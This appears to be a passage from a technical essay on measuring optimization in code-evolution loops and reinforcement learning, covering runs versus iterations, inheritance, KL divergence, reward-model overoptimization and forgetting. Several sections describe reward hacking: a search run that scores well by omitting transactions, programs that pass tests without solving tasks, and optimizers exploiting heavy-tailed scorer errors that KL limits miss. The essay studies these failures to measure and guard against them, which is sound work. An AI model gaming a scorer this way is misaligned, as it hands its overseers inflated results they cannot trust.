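A reported result is often the best of several runs. In their September 2026 paper, *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues studied how to split 8,000 proposals between the number of runs, which they call seeds, and the number of iterations in each. Choosing the best of 40 finished runs adds 5.32 bits of selection budget to any selection within each run. More iterations per run allow more rounds of inheritance. Varying the number of runs and the number of iterations separately shows how much of a result comes from restarting and how much from running each search longer.

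The best split between runs and iterations varied widely. With a tenth of the full budget on the server task, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve stopped benefiting after 40 iterations. On the broadcast planner, EvoX went from worst with one run to best with forty, which is the reversal mentioned earlier.

More runs also make it more likely that the top-scoring result is an exploit. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs on transaction scheduling exploited the task by leaving out nearly all the transactions. A researcher had a 5% chance of seeing this exploit with one run and a 15% chance with three. Taking the top score from all 40 runs was certain to select it.

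### Separating inheritance from everything else

The equivalent sample count compares a whole loop with independent sampling, so it measures the combined effect of inheritance, feedback and the choice of parent. Researchers have tried to separate these effects in several experiments.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an evolutionary system from Sakana AI and tests it on circle packing with three ways of choosing which program to edit. One always edits the starting program, another always edits the best program so far (hill climbing), and the third chooses at random, favouring programs with high scores and few offspring. The third did best. Hill climbing started well but soon levelled off, and always editing the starting program did worst. The first two differ in feedback as well as inheritance, because the model got no feedback when it edited the starting program.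 Comparing hill climbing with the weighted random choice isolates the effect of the rule for choosing a parent.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of inheritance. In hill sampling, a fixed model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as high. In the control, repeated sampling, the model always edits the original program. Both methods use the same number of model calls, and neither shows the model any output from running the code, so they differ only in which program the model edits.

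Hill sampling clearly did best on circle packing, where one run set a record among published methods after 14 rounds of 512 edits. It also did best on an Erdős problem about the smallest possible overlap between a function and its complement. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of integers, the methods did equally well. The selection budget did not predict these results well. On the Erdős problem, the version with 512 edits per round was one of the two best methods with a budget of 90 bits over ten rounds, while the version with 64 edits per round had a budget of 482 bits over eighty rounds.

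Beck and colleagues also tried archives, several parents at once, separate subpopulations, deliberate diversity and execution feedback on the Erdős problem, but none improved on hill sampling. This seems to conflict with the early plateau that Lange and colleagues found for hill climbing. The difference may come from the amount of sampling per step. ShinkaEvolve's main circle-packing run used about 150 programs, so a greedy search of that size has few chances to escape a poor parent, whereas hill sampling tries at least 64 edits before moving on.

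Some of the gain from seeing earlier programs doesn't depend on selection by score. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared three methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each. Two were independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve. The third showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, which makes it close to a neutral run until the final choice of the best program. On the Heilbronn problem, this third method reached 0.0365, compared with 0.0356 for ShinkaEvolve and 0.0334 for independent sampling. Each figure comes from very few runs, but we shouldn't attribute all of a loop's lead over independent samples to the scorer.

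The prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve reached the best known circle packing in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three without them. If the engineer's loop uses hints, the pool of independent samples must be generated with the same hints.

"Lineage Is Memory" (Yang and Shi, October 2026) varies inheritance and feedback separately and measures how much each adds to average accuracy across seven tasks.

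| What the model revises | What it sees | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original | No feedback | 0.515 |
| The original | Four failed cases | 0.633 |
| The original | A summary of all failures, with the right answers | 0.789 |
| The best so far | Four failed cases | 0.946 |

Showing the model four failed cases with inheritance worked better than showing it a summary of every failure without inheritance. Using a larger model to write the revisions gave no clear gain. However, Yang and Shi did not test inheritance without feedback, and inheritance changes the feedback because the cases a revision solves drop off the list of failures and the model sees others. On the five tasks with room to improve, runs with inheritance showed the model 46% to 86% of the cases, while runs that restarted from the original each time showed it the same four.

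An equivalent sample count can also be found when the result is a success rate instead of a score. In one of these tasks, the model had to write a prompt for sorting support tickets into six queues whose names it didn't know. In ten runs that always revised the original prompt after seeing four failures, none of the 70 revisions sorted every ticket correctly. With inheritance, nine runs in ten succeeded within seven revisions. Given no successes in 70 attempts, we can say with 95% confidence that a single revision of the original succeeds less than 4.2% of the time. Independent revisions would therefore need at least 54 attempts to succeed 90% of the time, compared with seven with inheritance, which is a gain of at least 2.9 bits (log₂(54/7)).

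### Which tasks reward inheritance

Inheritance helps when a good solution consists of several improvements that can be made one at a time. If a program needs five independent changes and the model makes each correctly one time in eight, a single draw has a 1 in 32,768 chance of getting all five right, which is 15 bits. A loop that attempts one change at a time and keeps each success needs about 40 attempts. This works only if partial progress raises the score and later edits preserve earlier gains.

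Oved and colleagues explain the Heilbronn results in these terms, as a long path on which editing a good program keeps improving it. On their other four tasks, a fresh sample was almost as good as an edit. Circle packing probably has a shorter path because one program can leave most of the search to a standard numerical optimizer. In the study by Gideoni and colleagues, independent sampling with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within 0.2% of ShinkaEvolve's packing.

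Inheritance also helps when the necessary information arrives in pieces, as with the queue names, but it helps little when the model can already produce the answer. Yang and Shi built most of their tasks by withholding rules from the starting prompt, which favours loops that accumulate information. The average gain from inheritance was 0.088 on two public benchmarks, compared with 0.238 on the seven main tasks.

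The effect of iteration is harder to predict from a task description than these cases suggest. Gideoni and colleagues expected iteration to help with the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, because models tend to build an answer directly instead of extending known constructions. But in eleven dimensions, independent sampling and their iterative method both reached 438 spheres, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. A small pilot that plots both curves against tokens is more reliable than a prediction from the task description.

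Sometimes the starting point limits both sampling and inheritance. In the integer-set problem, the starting code that Beck and colleagues used searched only among integers below 250, while the best known solutions are sparse sets whose members can be in the millions. Every method stalled at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. A separate hill-sampling run with a different model, no starting code and a hint about sparse sets reached 99%. Such a hint would also improve the independent samples, so the score could rise substantially without changing the equivalent sample count.

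## When KL from the base model tracks optimization and when it does not

Researchers state how hard they have optimized as a KL divergence from the base model far more often than as an equivalent sample count. KL divergence reflects every change in the distribution of outputs, while an equivalent sample count describes one result on one scorer's scale. Because KL divergence depends only on the two output distributions, it applies equally to best-of-n, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or a new prompt. If a share p of base outputs pass a test, any method that produces only passing outputs must have a divergence of at least log₂(1/p) bits.

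A limit on KL also limits rare outputs. If the base model produces some kind of output with probability p, a model D bits away from it produces that kind with probability at most

(D + 1) / log₂(1/p)

A divergence of 1 bit limits the probability of the one-in-a-million programs that delete the transaction log to 10%, and the exact maximum is 6.8%. This limit is much weaker than the n-times cap, but it holds for trained models, which have no such cap.

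KL divergence also limits gains in true value. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can raise their average by at most σ√(2K). Best-of-64 has a divergence of 3.17 nats, so its limit is 2.52 standard deviations. With a perfect scorer, it raises the average by 2.34 standard deviations. Best-of-n therefore achieves nearly the largest gain its divergence allows when the scorer is right.

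### Equal divergence, unequal optimization

Gao and colleagues tested what happens when the scorer is wrong. Their "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, two curves fitted the results:

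best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how well the proxy works at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors take over. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The table uses invented coefficients (α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, α = 0.5 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning) to show the pattern they found.

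| KL divergence | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 nat (1.4 bits) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 6.25 nats (9.0 bits) | 1.25 (peak) | 0.91 |
| 10 nats (14.4 bits) | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| 106 nats (153 bits) | out of reach | 1.55 (peak) |

At a KL divergence of 10 nats, best-of-n is past its peak but reinforcement learning is still improving, so the divergence alone is not enough to tell whether more optimization would help or hurt.

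Best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ because best-of-n stays close to the base model, with a KL divergence that grows only as log n, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues found that the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Hilton and Gao had already warned in an earlier OpenAI post that "not all nats are equal", and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between algorithms.

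Within one method, KL tracked optimization well. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made the gold score level off earlier but didn't change the gold score at a given KL, so the penalty acted like stopping early. Plotting gold score against proxy score instead of KL made best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike, so comparisons between methods should report the proxy score as well as KL.

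The exact shape of the curves is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d.

Aouad and colleagues add a limit that depends on the training data. If people supply M comparisons, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true value is at most

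σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Even with p = 1, the gain from 600 comparisons can't exceed what 7.1 nats would allow, and the gain from 300,000 can't exceed what 13.3 nats would allow. Using 500 times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37%. Divergence beyond these levels does not further the true goal.

Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. The best gold score grew roughly as √(log M), much more slowly than √M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the √(log M) formula. The theory predicts only a plateau, because it assumes a proxy that gives the best possible estimate of true value from the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true value. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw requires a proxy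 that makes worse mistakes on unfamiliar outputs.

The KL divergence at which the decline starts also changes when the reward model does. Wolf and colleagues saw a collapse beyond about 200 nats in their first round but not in their fourth, where runs restarted from the same base model with a retrained reward model. An engineer who found a safe KL limit in one round would have to measure it again after changing the reward model.

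### Forgetting

Training a model on one task often damages its other abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the KL divergence between the base and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much those other abilities declined. If this holds generally, KL is a useful measure of side effects even where it is a poor measure of optimization.

In one study, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, under dozens of settings. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy on the new task. A quadratic function of KL from the base model explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% in a small image-classification task.

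The small task also allowed a more direct test. The network had to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly accurate labelling was closest to the base model in KL divergence and trained on it. With these labels, supervised fine-tuning forgot less than reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation because they changed the divergence on purpose.

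Later checks on language models found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation was 0.52, so KL explained about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one task and often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task. KL seems to be a reasonable warning sign for forgetting, but it does not reliably predict it.

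Shenfeld and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as staying close to the base model, while Gao and colleagues describe it as using far more KL than necessary. The claims are compatible because the first compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and the second compares it with best-of-n. Best-of-n also shows that forgetting comes from training, not from divergence itself. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers moves the output distribution 10 nats from the base model's, but the model forgets nothing because its weights never change.

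*RL's Razor* also measures KL in the opposite direction, averaging over the base model's outputs. For best-of-20 without ties, this gives a value almost eight times as large, so you can't use a threshold from one literature in the other.

### Large divergence with little selection

Suppose the engineer lowers her model's temperature from 1 to 0.7 and changes nothing else. If each token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the likelier option rises to 88%, and the divergence is 0.031 bits per token. Over a 500-token program this comes to 15.7 bits, the same as best-of-n with about 147,000 candidates, even though no scorer has ranked any outputs.

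A new prompt can have a larger effect on KL. If the model answers in French one time in a million, asking for French moves its outputs by about 20 bits. An agent that looks up a 12-digit order number and copies it into its answer is about 40 bits from a model that has to guess the number. Those 40 bits are real information, but they came from a database, not from selection.

Training produces similar differences between equally capable models. The imitating model in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* scored about the same on three mathematics tests as an early checkpoint of its teacher, at less than half the divergence (0.010 against 0.022). The paper's formula averages over sampled tokens, so these figures are in nats per token, or 144 and 317 bits for a 10,000-token answer.

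One of the three tests was also used to choose between versions of the models. On the other two, the imitator averaged 75.3 and the checkpoint 75.4, so the conclusion that equally skilled models can have very different divergences still holds. The imitator looks a little less successful on those two tests, where it kept 46% of the teacher's improvement over the base, compared with 54% on all three.

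Divergence can rise while skill falls. When the researchers continued training from the checkpoint on a second batch of data, the model's divergence rose from 0.022 to 0.030 and its average score fell from 70.6 to 68.4. After three batches, the imitating model scored higher than the first teacher and had a lower divergence (0.037 against 0.041).

The engineer can exclude much of the irrelevant change by measuring KL on scores instead of texts, because a change of style that never affects the score then adds nothing to the KL. If the imitator's accuracy had risen from 67.9% to 71.1% on every problem, the KL computed only on whether each answer is right would be about 0.003 bits per problem, compared with 144 bits for the texts.

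KL computed on scores can still include changes that selection didn't cause. For example, a new prompt that makes programs faster changes the scores, and only a comparison with a neutral run can separate the prompt's effect from the scorer's.

### Small divergence with a badly exploited scorer

KL also doesn't measure whether the scorer is right. Suppose 10% of a model's programs solve the task, and another 10% pass the tests without solving it. A model that writes only correct programs and one that writes only incorrect programs that pass can both be 3.32 bits from the base model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the verifier's verdict is the only feedback, the training record would be the same whichever accepted answers were wrong. A KL penalty uses only the model and the verdicts, so it can't guarantee a reduction in wrong answers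 without also reducing right ones. Checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct provides the missing information.

In that example the base model already cheats often. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, shows that KL can also fail when cheating is extremely rare. The proof concerns heavy-tailed scores, where the probability of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential.

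Suppose a faulty timer adds an error to each program's score. The error is unrelated to the program's quality and exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1, so its average is 2. Now let an optimizer raise the share of programs with errors above t to 10/t, while keeping relative shares the same within that group and within the rest. Errors above t average 2t, so these programs contribute 20 to the average error. The average error rises from 2 to about 22 for any large t.

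| Threshold t | Share above t, base | Share above t, optimized | KL divergence (bits) | Rényi divergence, order 2 (bits) | Largest rise for any output (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.86 | 6.66 | 9.97 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.12 | 6.66 | 13.29 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.015 | 6.66 | 16.61 |

As t increases, the optimizer exploits rarer and more extreme errors, and the KL divergence falls towards zero. The average score is eleven times the original, but true quality hasn't changed. Even an optimizer that used all of the last row's 0.015 bits to raise quality could raise it by at most 0.15 standard deviations, by the √(2K) limit.

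The same result would require many bits if the errors had an exponential tail. For exponentially distributed errors with a mean of 2, raising the mean to 22 would take at least 11.0 bits.

The theorem requires a heavy tail under the base model, but errors needn't be independent of quality. It shows only that such policies exist, not whether training would find one. In 10,000 base samples, the chance of seeing an error above 10,000 is about 1 in 10,000. If training did find such programs, scores in the tens of thousands would stand out in the logs, so the engineer should look at the highest scores and not just the average. This check would be less effective against a model that could figure out how to trigger the error without first encountering it by chance.

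The paper's tests showed little sign of heavy tails in current reward models. Scores from the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model on 16,000 generated texts looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL from the base model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They couldn't search all possible texts, and they expect heavier tails where rewards depend on events in the world, such as financial returns.

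Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true scores fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and value are not independent, so that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. If so, the KL penalty can't fully explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked.

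One remedy is to cap the scores, which removes the heavy tail. That suits a timer, but a trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss. Another is to replace KL with a measure that gives more weight to large increases in probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting a Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a family of heavy tails where limiting KL does not. The family doesn't include power laws like the timer's, but the table shows why the approach helps, since a limit of 3 bits on the order 2 divergence would rule out every row, while the same limit on KL would allow them all.

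Best-of-n falls between the two. It would need about 154 candidates, or 5.8 bits of KL divergence, to reach an average error of 22, because it can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. It is still vulnerable to heavy tails, since the programs it selects would mostly be those with the largest timer errors.

The choice of base can also weaken a KL limit. A base model that imitates a trusted person has to leave some probability for behaviour it can't rule out. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to something the person would never do. A policy that always does that thing has a KL divergence of only 6.64 bits from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a more pessimistic imitator, which withholds probability from anything the person might never do and asks for help when too little remains,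 though it may need to ask often.

### Which reference to use in a loop

Many training loops replace the reference model during training. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used by Gao and colleagues, implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the model, not the original. In one of the methods that Wolf and colleagues tested, each round started from a mixture of earlier models' weights, and the KL penalty was measured from that starting point. Penalties of this kind limit how fast a model changes but not how far it can eventually move from the original.

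Suppose a harmful output has a base probability of one in a million, and three rounds of training raise it as follows.

| Round | Probability of the harmful output | KL from the previous round (bits) | KL from the original (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.62 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.84 | 13.1 |

An engineer who allowed up to 1 bit per round would approve all three rounds. The per-round figures add up to 1.58 bits, but the final model is 13.1 bits from the original. Limiting how much any output's probability can rise is safer in this respect, because the per-round limits multiply to give a limit for the whole process. If no output can become more than four times as likely in one round, none can become more than 64 times as likely in three.

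When a program around the model does the selecting and the model's weights never change, the KL divergence between the model before and after selection is zero, however strongly the program selects. Comparing individual calls also misses the selection, because it acts through later prompts, which contain earlier winners. Measuring it requires treating the model and the program as one system and comparing that system's final outputs with those of another system.

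In her five rounds of selecting the best of four edits, with normally distributed changes, the final programs had a KL divergence of 19.5 bits from a single unselected edit and 4.0 bits from the neutral run.

| Reference | Question it answers | What it counts besides selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model or single call | How far have the outputs moved in total? | Drift, new prompts, feedback, tools, lost variety |
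| Previous round | How much did this round change? | The same, for one round only |
| Neutral run | How much of the change comes from choosing by score? | Nothing, if the two runs differ only in the choice |

For safety questions about unfamiliar outputs, the original model is usually the right reference, since drift can be harmful whether or not a scorer caused it. The previous round is a useful reference for keeping training stable. Measuring optimization power in a loop requires the neutral run as the reference.

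### Estimating the divergence

If a trained model's token probabilities are available, the engineer can average the log probability ratios of sampled texts, as she did for the retrained model. The reference must not use a setting such as top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens. A text containing even one discarded token would have zero probability under the reference, making the divergence infinite.

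The average can also miss the outputs that matter most. In the last row of the timer example, one program in a thousand exploits the error. A sample of 500 programs contains no such program 61% of the time, and the estimated divergence is then slightly below zero. *Retaining by Doing* estimated its divergences from 100 examples, which is enough to detect broad changes in the output but not rare ones.

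Whole systems are harder to measure. If an agent calls a model forty times, runs tests and revises its work, many different sequences of calls could end in the same program. The program's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences, which nobody can calculate. An engineer can only run the system and the reference many times and compare the samples.

Some methods give a high-confidence lower bound on KL without assuming anything about the distributions. McAllester and Stratos (2018) showed in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that with N samples from the reference, no such method can reliably report more than log₂ N bits, even with complete knowledge of the other distribution.

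The proof uses a second reference that samples from the real one but, with probability 1/N, substitutes an output from the selected system. Every output is at least 1/N times as likely under this second reference as under the selected system, so the selected system's divergence from it is at most log₂ N bits. But N samples from the second reference contain no substituted outputs at least a quarter of the time, and they then look exactly like samples from the real one. A method that gave estimates above log₂ N bits for the real reference would therefore overestimate the divergence from the second one too often. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit for cases where both distributions are known only from samples.

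The engineer can thus certify at most 9.97 bits with a thousand neutral runs, and at most 19.9 bits with a million. After 20 rounds of her edits, the true divergence from the neutral run was 15.4 bits, so she would need at least 43,000 neutral runs to certify it. The limit does not apply if she can calculate probabilities under the reference, or if she assumes a shape for the distributions, such as a normal curve. For large values, McAllester and Stratos recommend an estimator without guarantees.

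For shorter loops, the engineer can get a lower bound on the divergence by counting how often selected and neutral runs pass a fixed score. After five rounds, about 85% of selected runs and 6% of neutral runs would score above 3.5. The divergence between those two pass rates is 2.9 bits, and the divergence between the full distributions can't be smaller. With 200 selected runs and 1,000 neutral ones, allowing for sampling error would change the rates to about 80% and 7.5%, which lowers the bound to 2.3 bits. The chain rule gives an upper bound of 4.59 bits without any sampling, so she could report a divergence between 2.3 and 4.6 bits.
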